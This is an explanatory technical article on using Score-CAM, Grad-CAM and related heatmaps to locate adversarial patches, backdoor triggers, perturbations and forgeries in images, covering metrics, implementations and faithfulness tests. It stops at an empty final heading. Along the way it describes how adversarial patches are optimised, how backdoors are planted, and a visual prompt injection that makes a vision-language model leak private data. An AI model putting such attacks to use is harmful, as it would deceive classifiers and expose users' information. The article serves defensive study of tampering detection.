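# Using Score-CAM and other heatmaps to find manipulated regions in images

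## What a heatmap shows and how an image can be altered

A heatmap, or saliency map, is an overlay on an image that shows how much each region contributed to a model's output. Researchers developed heatmaps to explain why an image classifier (a model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes) chose a particular class. Heatmaps can also be used in security. If someone has changed an image to mislead the model, the change must affect the output, and the heatmap may show where the change is.

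Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) give the best-known example in *Adversarial Patch*. They photographed a banana and a notebook on a table, and VGG16, a widely used classifier, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. They then put a printed sticker on the table and took another photograph, which VGG16 labelled "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in view. A heatmap for "toaster" highlights this kind of sticker. In *SentiNet*, Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) pasted the toaster pattern onto a photograph of a dog, and the bright area of the heatmap fell on the pattern.

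Here the region that affected the output is also the region that someone tampered with. The two regions don't match in every image, and how useful heatmaps are for finding tampering depends on how often they do.

### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. Researchers designed Grad-CAM and Score-CAM for convolutional networks, which process this grid in layers. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), gives an example with an image of 32 by 32 pixels. A filter is a small block of weights, here 5 pixels by 5 pixels by 3 colours. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each of the 75 weights by the number beneath it, and stores the sum of the products plus a constant. Then it slides the filter along by a pixel and repeats the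 calculation. A filter 5 pixels wide fits into a row of 32 pixels in 28 positions, so the results form a grid of 28 by 28, called an activation map. Its values are high where the image resembles the pattern in the filter.

Six filters give six activation maps, which become the input to the next layer, where each filter spans all six. Between layers, the network sets negative values to zero (an operation called ReLU) and often shrinks the maps by keeping one value from each small block, which is called pooling. Training adjusts the filters' weights until the network's outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. Filters in the first layer tend to respond to edges and colour contrasts, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters. The last layers combine the resulting maps into one score per class. A function called softmax usually turns these scores into positive numbers that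 add up to one, which are reported as confidences such as 97%.

Activation maps keep the layout of the image, so a high value at the top left of a map comes from something towards the top left of the picture. Class activation mapping (CAM), the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, relies on this. It takes the activation maps of one layer, usually a late one, gives each map a weight, adds them up and enlarges the sum to the size of the image. The resulting heatmap has low resolution. If the maps measure 14 by 14 and the image 224 by 224, each cell covers a block 16 pixels on a side, and the heatmap shows soft blobs.

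Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight activation maps. Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describes the whole network as "a single differentiable score function" from raw pixels to class scores. This means that for any number inside the network, we can calculate how fast a class score would change if that number rose slightly. The gradient is the list of these rates. For a score of 3*a* − 2*b*, the gradient is (3, −2), because increasing *a* raises the score by three times the increase, and increasing *b* lowers it by twice the increase. In a real network, the rates hold only for small changes around the current image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each activation map and uses the average as that map's weight. Score-CAM uses no gradients. It masks the image with each map and uses the class score the model gives the masked image as that map's weight.

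Attackers also use gradients, carrying the same calculation back to the pixels to find whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the score for "toaster".

Every heatmap explains the score of one class, the target class, which need not be the class the model predicted. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) includes a picture that VGG16 scored at 49.6% for "bull mastiff" and only 0.2% for "tiger cat", yet the heatmap for each class highlighted the right animal. Anyone looking for tampering therefore has to choose a target class first. The predicted class is the natural choice, since after a successful attack it is usually the one the attacker wanted.

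### Kinds of alteration

The toaster sticker is an adversarial patch, a visible, confined pattern designed to make a model misread the image that contains it. Brown and colleagues produced it by optimisation. They pasted a candidate pattern into many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and used gradients to adjust it towards

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

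where *A* is the image *x* with the patch *p* pasted in at location *l* after a rotation or rescaling *t*, and *ŷ* is the class the attacker wants. The average runs over many scenes, so the finished patch works in scenes the attacker has never seen. A picture of a real toaster, which they pasted in as a control, did much worse. People can see a patch, but they may not see a threat in it. Brown and colleagues suggest that a passer-by might take it for art, and they also made a version that resembles a tie-dye peace sign.

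A backdoor takes more preparation because the attacker must first plant a response in the model, either by adding doctored examples to its training data or by editing its weights. The attacker later shows the model an image with the trigger, the pattern that sets off the response. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) write in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* that, for the attack to succeed, the model must perform as usual on ordinary images and the trigger must work with high probability. One of the models in Chou and colleagues' tests classifies a stop sign as a warning sign if there is a yellow flower on it. The flower has this effect only on a model with the matching backdoor. Many triggers, like the flower, are confined to one spot and are visible but innocent-looking. Others blend faintly into the whole image, and NIST (2025), the US standards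 institute, notes that a trigger may even be imperceptible.

A perturbation is a faint change spread over many or all pixels. The attacker looks for the altered image that gives the desired class the highest probability without changing any colour value by more than a small amount, often 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. People usually cannot see the difference and still recognise the original object, while the model predicts a different class. If the whole image was altered, it makes little sense to ask where the alteration is, although some regions may still affect the output more than others.

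Edited and forged images are often meant to deceive a person, and no model need be involved. Someone swaps a face, pastes an object into a news photograph or has a generator repaint part of a scene. The edit is usually confined to one region, though a generator can also produce an entire picture. Viewers see the new content but don't realise it is new. Forgeries can also target models. NIST reports that the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. Some involved deepfakes, which are faces that AI has synthesised or swapped, and others involved masks or pictures of other people.

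A visual prompt injection alters an image so that a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, follows instructions the attacker has placed in the image, for example to leak private information from the conversation. *Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks that use visible text or layout from attacks that use a perturbation and leave the image looking almost the same. Its tests cover perturbations spread over the whole image and others confined to a patch, so neither visibility nor location reliably identifies this kind of attack. Vision-language models also differ in design from VGG16, which is a convolutional network. They represent each part of an image by a vector, called an image token, and process these tokens together with the words of the user's question. Transformers, which are built around tokens, have largely replaced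 convolutional networks in vision since 2021, as Li and colleagues note, and heatmap methods have to be adapted to them.

### Altered, where, and with what effect

Detection is deciding whether an image was altered, and localisation is finding the altered region. A third question, about cause, is whether the alteration changed the model's output. These questions are easy to confuse because in the toaster case a single heatmap seems to answer all three. The causal question can be tested directly by covering the sticker and running the model again to see whether the output returns to "banana".

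A heatmap gives direct evidence only about which parts of an image influenced the model's output. This evidence is an estimate, and its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model used, varies between methods and between images.

A heatmap marks the regions that influenced a model's prediction, which are not always the regions that someone altered. Chou and colleagues pasted the toaster patch into 400 photographs and fooled the network with 338 of them. The other 62 also contained the patch, but a heatmap for the class the network predicted would not necessarily mark it. Wang and colleagues describe an unaltered photograph with the label "bicycle" that VGG16 classified as "person". By comparing the heatmaps for the two classes, they traced the error to a person in the picture, and they blamed the training data, in which most bicycle photographs also contain people. Heatmaps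 also highlight regions, normally the object, in ordinary photographs that a model classifies correctly.

A bright region on its own is weak evidence of tampering. The evidence is stronger when another fact about the region supports it, for instance that the region raises the model's score for "toaster" but contains no toaster.

The meaning of a heatmap also depends on which model it explains. In the toaster case, it explains the model under attack, and the bright region is whatever pushed that model towards the wrong class. A forged photograph may not have been made to fool a model. In that case, investigators train a separate detector to classify images as "real" or "forged" and draw the heatmap for "forged". The heatmap is computed in the same way, but the bright region now shows what led the detector to classify the image as it did. This region matches the edit only if the detector has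 learned to recognise traces of editing. If most of the forged pictures in its training set had plain backgrounds, the detector might score well on similar pictures by responding to the background. Its heatmaps would then highlight the background and miss a swapped face.

### Measures of success

The two basic measures of detection are the true-positive rate, which is the share of altered images that a method flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of clean images that it flags. The chance that a flagged image is really altered also depends on how common altered images are. For example, if 100 of 10,000 images are altered, a detector with a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 5% catches 99 altered images and raises 495 false alarms, so five in six of its alarms are false. The true-positive rate also depends on which altered images a study counts. Chou and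 colleagues compute it for their patch over the 338 images that fooled the network and leave out the 62 that did not. That is reasonable for a defence, but the resulting rate does not measure how well the method detects altered images in general.

Most detectors produce a score, and the user picks a threshold above which an image counts as altered. Lowering the threshold raises both the true-positive rate (the share of altered images flagged) and the false-positive rate (the share of clean images flagged). AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises this trade-off. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen altered image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives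 1. Since the area includes thresholds with too many false alarms to be usable, a detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the threshold a user would choose.

Localisation needs a different kind of measure. One approach makes a mask from the part of the heatmap above a threshold. Chou and colleagues, for example, set the threshold at 15% of the heatmap's maximum. Intersection over union is then the area shared by the mask and the altered region, divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for an exact match.

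When the target is small, even a small overshoot greatly lowers the intersection over union. Suppose a mask of 20 by 20 pixels is centred on a trigger of 10 by 10. The mask covers the whole trigger and extends only 5 pixels past it on each side, but they share 100 pixels out of a combined 400, so the score is only 0.25. A mask that covered half the trigger and nothing else would score 0.5, although a defender who wants to blot out the trigger would much prefer the first mask. Coarse activation maps make the problem worse, because a mask built from whole cells of 16 by 16 pixels could score at most 100/256, or about 0.39, on this trigger.

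The other approach, which needs no threshold, calculates what share of the heatmap's total value falls inside the region of interest. Wang and colleagues call this the "energy-based pointing game" and apply it to boxes drawn around ordinary objects. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, apply it to adversarial patches under the name "energy ratio". Their patches measure 64 by 64 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, so a uniform heatmap would score 8.2%, the patch's share of the area. With ordinary patches aimed at a chosen class, Grad-CAM scored about 76%.

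A share like this means little without a baseline, the share a uniform heatmap would get. Wang and colleagues left out images in which the object filled more than half the frame, but a uniform heatmap would still score nearly 50% on an object just under that limit. The measure also ignores shape, so a heatmap with all its weight on one pixel of the patch would score 100% without showing how far the patch extends.

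## How Score-CAM builds a heatmap

The original CAM, Grad-CAM and Score-CAM all build the heatmap from a weighted sum of one layer's activation maps $A^1, A^2, \ldots$ and differ mainly in the weights. In Grad-CAM and Score-CAM the heatmap is

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here *c* is the target class, $\alpha_k^c$ is the weight of map *k* for that class, and ReLU sets negative totals to zero. The original CAM uses the same sum without the ReLU. An activation map shows where a filter's pattern appears, but not whether that pattern counts towards "toaster", "dog" or no class. The weights must supply that information, so bad weights can leave a sticker dark in the heatmap even when the network responded to it strongly.

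### CAM and its pooling layer

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced the original CAM in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. It works only on networks that end in a certain way. After the last convolutional layer, such a network reduces each activation map to its total (or its average, which differs only by a constant factor) and computes every class score as a weighted sum of these totals. The name for this reduction is global average pooling. If $w_k^c$ is the weight that the network learned to give map *k* when scoring class *c*, the class score is

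$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} A^k(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} \underbrace{\sum_k w_k^c A^k(x,y)}_{\text{heatmap at } (x,y)}$$

Swapping the order of the sums gives the right-hand side, where the inner sum is the heatmap. CAM uses the network's own weights, $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c$, so it doesn't have to estimate them. Without a ReLU, the cells of the heatmap add up to the class score. If the score for "toaster" is 12 and the cells around the sticker add up to 9, those cells contributed three quarters of the score. Neither Grad-CAM nor Score-CAM breaks down the score this exactly for a network like VGG16.

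VGG16 has no pooling layer of this kind. It passes its last activation maps through fully connected layers, in which each unit uses every position of every map. To use CAM on it, Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a new convolutional layer and a pooling layer, then trained the modified network further on 1.3 million images. The error rate for their VGG network's top prediction rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. For AlexNet, an older classifier, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and they had to add two more convolutional layers to recover most of the lost accuracy.

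For someone trying to find what fooled the model in use, retraining is a bigger problem than the loss of accuracy because it produces a different model. A patch tuned to the original model may have no effect on the retrained one, and further training may weaken a backdoor.

### Grad-CAM and its gradients

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) removed the need for a special layer in *Grad-CAM*. They set the weight of each map to the average gradient of the class score over that map:

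$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k(x,y)}$$

where $S_c$ is the class score before softmax and *Z* is the number of cells in the map. In a network that does have CAM's pooling layer, every cell of map *k* has the same gradient, $w_k^c$, so the average is also $w_k^c$ and Grad-CAM reproduces CAM. In VGG16 the gradient varies from cell to cell and the averaging throws that variation away. In return, the method works on a model exactly as it stands, and it needs only one forward run and part of a backward one.

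The ReLU in the general formula comes from this work. Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned that cells with negative totals probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without the ReLU, the heatmaps sometimes highlighted more than the target class, and localisation got worse.

Wang and colleagues, who developed Score-CAM, raised two objections to gradients as weights. One is saturation. A gradient measures what a slight increase in a feature would do to the score, and this can differ greatly from what the feature is already doing. Take a score that depends on the strength *a* of a single feature as

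$$y = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - a)$$

The score rises from 0 to 1 as *a* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *a* = 2 the gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the feature no weight, even though removing the feature would lower the score from 1 to 0. Networks built with ReLUs can contain many flat stretches like this one. An adversarial patch may well push the relevant features onto one, since its maker has used optimisation to activate them as strongly as possible.

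Wang and colleagues call their other objection to Grad-CAM "false confidence". If Grad-CAM gives one map a larger weight than another, the region it highlights should matter at least as much to the score. They checked this by picking activation maps at random, enlarging them, and showing the model only the part of the picture that each map highlighted. In their example, Grad-CAM gave three maps weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, but the map with the largest weight, which highlighted a head, raised the target score the least. They suspect that both the averaging and the vanishing gradients cause this.

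That test covers only one picture, and it assumes, as Score-CAM does, that a region's contribution is the score it gets on its own. But Selvaraju and colleagues' own data suggest that gradients and masking often disagree. They compared heatmaps with occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the score changes. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM's rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254, higher than CAM's 0.208 but far below the 1 that would mean perfect agreement.

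### Score-CAM step by step

Score-CAM drops the gradient and tries each map out. For an image *X* and a target class *c*, the procedure is:

1. Run *X* through the model and store the activation maps of the chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image, interpolating between cells.
3. Rescale each enlarged map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Call the result $H^k$.
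4. Multiply the image by $H^k$, pixel by pixel. The image stays as it was where $H^k$ is 1 and goes blank where $H^k$ is 0.
5. Run the model on each of these masked images and note the score for class *c*.
6. Subtract the score that the model gives a baseline image $X_b$, in which every value is zero.
7. Turn the differences into weights with softmax.
8. Multiply each original map by its weight, add up the results, apply ReLU and enlarge the sum to the size of the image.

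In symbols, steps 3 to 7 are

$$H^k = \frac{\mathrm{Up}(A^k) - \min \mathrm{Up}(A^k)}{\max \mathrm{Up}(A^k) - \min \mathrm{Up}(A^k)}, \qquad s_k = f^c(X \circ H^k) - f^c(X_b), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where Up enlarges a map, $\circ$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $f^c$ is the model's score for class *c*.

Score-CAM uses the rescaled maps only to compute the scores. Step 8 uses the original values, so if two maps have the same weight, the one with stronger activations contributes more to the heatmap.

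"Blank" here means dull grey, not black, because Wang and colleagues subtract the average colour of the training images before a picture enters the network, so a value of zero corresponds to that average. The masked images are photographs that fade into grey at the edges of a blob, and the training images included nothing like this.

Score-CAM tests each activation map separately, so it measures the effect of a region on its own. This works well for the toaster sticker, which its makers optimised to work in any scene. It works less well for an alteration whose effect depends on another region. Suppose a class score rises only when two regions are both visible, and each region has its own activation map. Neither masked image raises the score, so both maps get low weights.

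### Where the softmax goes

The original paper is ambiguous about how to compute the weights. In the running text, Wang and colleagues define the model's output as a probability for each class, produced by the classifier's usual softmax across classes. The weight of a map is the increase in that probability over the baseline, so it can be negative. In their Algorithm 1, *f* is the raw class score, and the softmax runs across the maps, so the weights are all positive and add up to one. The equations above follow Algorithm 1.

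Implementations of Score-CAM weight the maps differently. TorchCAM, a library of heatmap methods, applies softmax across the maps, and so does the copy of the widely used pytorch-grad-cam code on Hugging Face. InterpretDL, another library, weights each map by the class probability of the masked image, with no baseline and no softmax across maps. Score-CAM can therefore produce different heatmaps for the same image and model, depending on the implementation.

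Under Algorithm 1, the choice of baseline doesn't affect the weights, because subtracting the same number from every $s_k$ multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax by the same factor. TorchCAM therefore gets the same weights even though it subtracts the score of the unmasked image, while the paper subtracts the score of the blank one. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists sensitivity to the baseline among Score-CAM's weaknesses. For the subtracted baseline, this is true only when the weights are plain increases in score, without a softmax.

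The scale of the scores matters under Algorithm 1 because a softmax across the maps turns them into weights. If one map scores 2 points above another, its weight is 7.4 times as large, and at 10 points the ratio is about 22,000. Raw scores have no fixed range, so the same method can produce a nearly even blend of maps on one network and a heatmap dominated by a single map on another. If the scores were probabilities, they would lie between 0 and 1, so the softmax could never make one weight more than 2.7 times another, and the heatmaps for "toaster" and "dog" would look much the same.

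### A worked example

Take an image divided into four cells, with a dog at top left, a sticker at bottom right and background in the other two. The layer has three activation maps:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The network responds twice as strongly to the dog as to the sticker. After rescaling, each map's highest value is 1, so (ignoring the interpolation) the masked images show the dog alone, the sticker alone and the background alone.

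If the target class is "toaster" and the three masked images score 0, 2 and 0 above the baseline, the exponentials are $e^0 = 1$, $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^0 = 1$. They add up to 9.39, so the weights are 0.107, 0.787 and 0.107. The dog's cell in the heatmap is 4 × 0.107 = 0.43 and the sticker's is 2 × 0.787 = 1.57. If the target class is "dog" and the scores are 2, 0 and 0, the dog's map gets the weight of 0.787 instead.

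| Target class | Weights | Dog cell | Sticker cell | Each background cell | Sticker's share of the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| toaster | 0.107, 0.787, 0.107 | 0.43 | 1.57 | 0.11 | 71% |
| dog | 0.787, 0.107, 0.107 | 3.15 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 6% |

Both rows use the same image, model and activation maps. Someone who sees a dog and generates the heatmap for "dog" gets a result that looks normal, with the sticker nearly as dark as the background. They have to generate the heatmap for "toaster" to reveal the sticker.

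If the sticker raised the score for "toaster" without making it the top class, a heatmap for the predicted class misses the sticker. Score-CAM has a small advantage for checking other classes, because every masked run returns scores for all of them. Once the runs are done, heatmaps for the top ten classes take hardly more computation than a heatmap for one, while Grad-CAM needs a new backward run for each class.

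In the example, the dog's cell holds 19% of the "toaster" heatmap, even though showing the dog adds nothing to the "toaster" score. This happens because softmax never gives a map a weight of zero, and the dog's map has strong activations. If the weights were the score increases themselves (0, 2, 0), the sticker would hold 100% of the heatmap.

The weight given to irrelevant maps is harmless when there are only three maps, but a real layer may have 512. If one map responds to the sticker and scores 2 points above the baseline, while the other 511 score 0, the sticker's map gets 1.4% of the total weight and the rest share 98.6%. For the sticker to stand out, either its map must have a much larger lead, such as 10 points, which would give it about 98% of the weight, or many maps must respond to it.

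### What a cold region means

A part of a heatmap can be dark for several different reasons, so darkness does not necessarily mean the model ignored that part of the image.

The simplest explanation for a dark region in the heatmap is that no filter in the chosen layer responded there. All the maps are near zero in that cell, so no choice of weights can make it bright. The region may still have played a part in earlier layers.

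In other cases the filters did respond, but their maps had low weights for this target class. For example, the sticker drove the model's actual prediction, and it is cold in the "dog" heatmap only because that heatmap was computed for a different class from the one the model predicted.

A region can also be cold because it lowers the class's score. Suppose that in the worked example, showing the dog alone lowers the score for "toaster" by 2 points. The scores are now −2, 2 and 0, and the weights become 0.016, 0.867 and 0.117. The dog's cell falls from 19% of the heatmap to 3%, while each background cell, which has no effect on the score, holds 6%. Both look cold on a colour scale, so an observer can't tell that the dog lowers the score and that covering it would make the model more confident in "toaster".

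Algorithm 1 can't show evidence against a class, because its weights are always positive. For the same reason, the final ReLU changes nothing unless the maps contain negative values. Plain increases used as weights can be negative, but the ReLU then sets any negative result to zero, so the region looks just as cold.

Grad-CAM and Score-CAM can also show evidence against a class. Selvaraju and colleagues flip the sign of the gradients in Grad-CAM to map the regions whose removal would make the model more confident in the target class. With Score-CAM, one can look for negative scores $s_k$ before the softmax. This is worth doing when the attacker wanted to hide something. For example, a sticker that stops a detector from reporting a person may work mainly by lowering the "person" score, and the ordinary heatmap for "person" could leave the sticker dark.

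Bright regions can also mislead, because libraries often rescale the finished heatmap to a fixed range before display. tf-keras-vis, a library for Keras, does so by default. After rescaling, every heatmap that isn't completely flat has a spot at full brightness, even if the photograph is untouched and no region mattered much.

### Cost and resolution

For a 224-pixel image, VGG16's last convolutional layer produces 512 activation maps, each on a 14 by 14 grid. Score-CAM needs over 500 model runs to build one heatmap: one to get the maps, 512 on masked images, and one more on the baseline if it uses one. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. TorchCAM processes the masked images in batches of 32 by default, or 16 batches for VGG16. This is practical for examining one suspicious photograph, but making a heatmap for every frame from a camera that classifies 30 frames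 a second would take more than 15,000 model runs every second.

Score-CAM's extra computation does not make its heatmap more detailed than Grad-CAM's, because both methods add up the same maps, whose cells are 16 pixels wide. A trigger of 4 by 4 pixels fills a sixteenth of the area of one cell. Even if only the cell over the trigger lights up, interpolation turns it into a soft hump 32 pixels wide. Cutting the hump at 15% of its maximum, the threshold that Chou and colleagues used, leaves a mask of about 580 pixels around a trigger of 16 pixels. The intersection over union is therefore about 0.03, even though the heatmap highlights the right place.

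The cell with the highest activation may not be the one over the manipulated region. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, a cell's value can depend on a window of the image 196 pixels across, because the filters in each earlier layer widen the area that affects it. Pixels near the middle of the window usually affect the value most, so the maps keep the layout of the image, but a small trigger could still raise the activation some distance away from it.

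A coarse grid also causes a problem for Score-CAM that Grad-CAM doesn't have. To score a map, Score-CAM has to show the model the trigger again in a masked image. If the map's only active cell is centred 8 pixels to one side of the trigger, the enlarged map drops to half its peak at the trigger, and the masked image shows the trigger mixed equally with grey. A trigger that depends on exact colours may then stop working, in which case its map gets a low weight even though the original trigger fooled the model.

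Wang and colleagues note that Score-CAM can use any convolutional layer. Earlier layers have finer grids, which help locate objects. Zhou and colleagues compared GoogLeNet, which has a final grid of 7 by 7, with a version they had cut back to 14 by 14. The cut-back network was worse at classification, with an error rate of 35.0% on its first guess against 31.9%, but it made fewer errors in drawing a box around the object, at 43.0% against 49.3% when they allowed five guesses. However, maps from earlier layers respond to simpler patterns, which many classes share. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became much worse at separating one class from another as they moved to shallower layers. This is a problem for finding tampering, because a tiny trigger needs the fine grid of an earlier layer, but the link to "toaster" forms in the late layers.

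### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues compared Score-CAM with Grad-CAM and several other methods on VGG16, using photographs from the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images.

They first tested whether the part of an image that the heatmap highlights is enough for the model to recognize the class. They multiplied each photograph by its heatmap, with half of the pixels blanked out, and ran the model again. Average drop is the mean percentage by which the class score falls, counting any rise as zero. If the model gives the whole photograph a score of 0.8 and the masked version 0.6, the drop is 25%. Average increase is the share of photographs whose score rises.

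Insertion and deletion track the class probability over many steps. For deletion, the experimenter removes pixels 1% at a time, starting with the hottest, and plots the probability against the fraction removed. If the heatmap ranks the pixels well, the probability falls sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts without the pixels and adds them in the same order, so a large area is better.

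The remaining measure, the energy-based pointing game, is the share of the heatmap inside the object's box. It uses 500 photographs, while the other measures use 2,000.

| Measure | Better when | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | lower | 47.8% | 31.5% |
| Average increase | higher | 19.6% | 30.6% |
| Insertion | higher | 0.357 | 0.386 |
| Deletion | lower | 0.089 | 0.077 |
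| Share inside the object's box | higher | 48.1% | 63.7% |

Score-CAM scores best on every measure, but by very different margins. Its largest leads are on average drop, average increase and the box measure. On insertion it is ahead by about 8%. Later researchers have criticised average drop, which also comes close to testing Score-CAM on its own method, because it masks an image and reads the class score, as Score-CAM does to set its weights. Insertion and deletion are less like that procedure, and Score-CAM's lead on them is smaller.

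None of the photographs in these tests had been manipulated. In the abstract of the first version, from October 2019, Wang and colleagues said they would show "more robustness under adversarial attack". They dropped that claim from the published abstract and showed heatmaps under noise only in an appendix.

The box measure in particular is unsuitable for tampering because it rewards heat on the labelled object. In a photograph of a dog with a toaster sticker, a useful heatmap for the predicted class highlights the sticker, not the dog, so a measure based on the dog's box would give it a low score. The 76% that Subramanya and colleagues measured for Grad-CAM on adversarial patches is closer to what a defender needs, but their comparison did not include Score-CAM.

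Wang and colleagues found that in a picture with several objects of the same class, Grad-CAM tended to highlight one of them and Score-CAM highlighted them all, which would help against an attacker who uses more than one sticker. They also drew heatmaps for a VGG16 before and after further training raised its accuracy from 22.0% to 90.1%, and the heat was much more concentrated in the accurate model. A diffuse heatmap may therefore mean that the model is poor, so it is only weak evidence that an image is clean. Score-CAM also passed a randomisation check, which tests whether scrambling the network's weights changes the heatmaps.

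### Later variants

Several methods extend Score-CAM by running more trials. Wang, Naidu and colleagues (2020) proposed SS-CAM, which adds random noise to each rescaled map, repeats the trial many times and averages the scores, so that a map's weight depends less on a single masked image. They report better faithfulness and localisation than Score-CAM on ImageNet photographs. IS-CAM averages the scores for versions of the masked image at different strengths. By default, TorchCAM uses 35 noisy samples per map for SS-CAM and 10 steps for IS-CAM. On VGG16, this takes about 18,000 model runs per heatmap for SS-CAM and 5,000 for IS-CAM.

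Faster Score-CAM goes the other way and tries out only some of the maps. In tf-keras-vis the user sets the number, and a larger number takes longer but gives a clearer heatmap. The method keeps the maps whose values vary most across the image, and this is a sensible shortcut for ordinary objects but a risky one for small triggers. On a 14 by 14 grid, a map with a value of 2 in one cell and 0 everywhere else has a standard deviation of 0.14. A map with a value of 1 in half of the cells has a standard deviation of 0.5. The map that found the trigger could be among the first to go. (gScoreCAM, a version for models that match images with text, uses gradients to choose the maps.)

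Layer-CAM returns to gradients but doesn't average them. As Dagnaw and colleagues describe it, each cell of each map gets its own weight, equal to the gradient at that cell if it is positive and zero otherwise. This makes the maps of earlier layers, which have a finer grid, more usable. Because it relies on gradients, Layer-CAM can also suffer from the saturation problem that Score-CAM was meant to avoid.

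Eigen-CAM doesn't use class scores. It takes the first principal component of the activation maps, the single pattern that accounts for the most variation in them. This needs little compute, but it can't target a class such as "toaster". If the dog produces the strongest activations, Eigen-CAM will tend to highlight the dog.

Score-CAM is still in use. Di Giammarco, Santone and colleagues drew Grad-CAM and Score-CAM heatmaps for brain scans in *A method for brain tumor detection and localization* (October 2026). In May 2026, the package page of pytorch-grad-cam listed Score-CAM and Eigen-CAM among its methods and showed Score-CAM on both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Oh and Noh, in *Beyond Softmax* (2025), name Score-CAM, Layer-CAM and Eigen-CAM among the main successors to Grad-CAM. SS-CAM and IS-CAM appear in Dagnaw and colleagues' survey and in TorchCAM, so they are available,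 but this is little evidence of how many people use them.

Di Giammarco and colleagues measured how similar the two heatmaps were for each scan and treated agreement as a sign of reliability, reasoning that the methods work on different principles. However, both methods add up the same activation maps and differ only in the weights, so where one region has strong activations in most of the maps, the two heatmaps will tend to agree whatever the model relied on. The researchers caution that, without a radiologist's outlines to compare against, the heatmaps show the model's attention, not the confirmed boundary of a tumour.

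## Whether heatmaps show what the model used

It is hard to check directly whether a heatmap is faithful, because nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained network relies on. One solution is to build a network that cannot use part of the image, so that any heat on that part is an error.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built such a network from VGG16. The last convolutional layer of their version produces 256 activation maps of 14 by 14 cells, and the fully connected layer after it has a separate weight for every cell of every map. They kept the weights for the bottom nine rows of cells at zero throughout training, so the values in those rows don't affect the class scores.

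The invisible part of the picture is smaller than nine fourteenths because a cell in the fifth row depends on a window of the image that reaches well below that row. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced these windows back and found that the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the picture, have no path to the class scores. They call this strip the dead zone. Losing it reduced accuracy only moderately. The network's top-ranked class was correct for 66.5% of ImageNet validation photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same network with all its weights in use.

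They then made two sets of 100 test pictures, each picture with two animals of the same class, one in view and one in the dead zone. For one set they joined the top of one photograph to the bottom strip of another. For the other they had the image generator DALL·E 3 draw one animal stacked on another. For each heatmap *L* they calculated

$$\mu(L) = \frac{\lVert L_{\text{dead zone}} \rVert_2}{\lVert L \rVert_2}$$

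where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared values. A faithful heatmap scores 0. A uniform one would score about 49%, the square root of 24%.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
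| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Every method except HiResCAM coloured the dead zone. Score-CAM did best of the other seven, but it led Grad-CAM by only about 3 points, and both methods' scores varied by 10 points or more from picture to picture. In Score-CAM's favour, a score of 20% means only about 4% of the total squared heat was in the dead zone. Eigen-CAM did no better than a uniform heatmap, which is unsurprising because it ignores class scores.

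These pictures are a hard test because the unseen animal activates the same filters as the visible one. The error is also difficult to notice in them, since the misplaced heat falls on an animal of the right class and looks like a sensible explanation.

### One weight for a whole map

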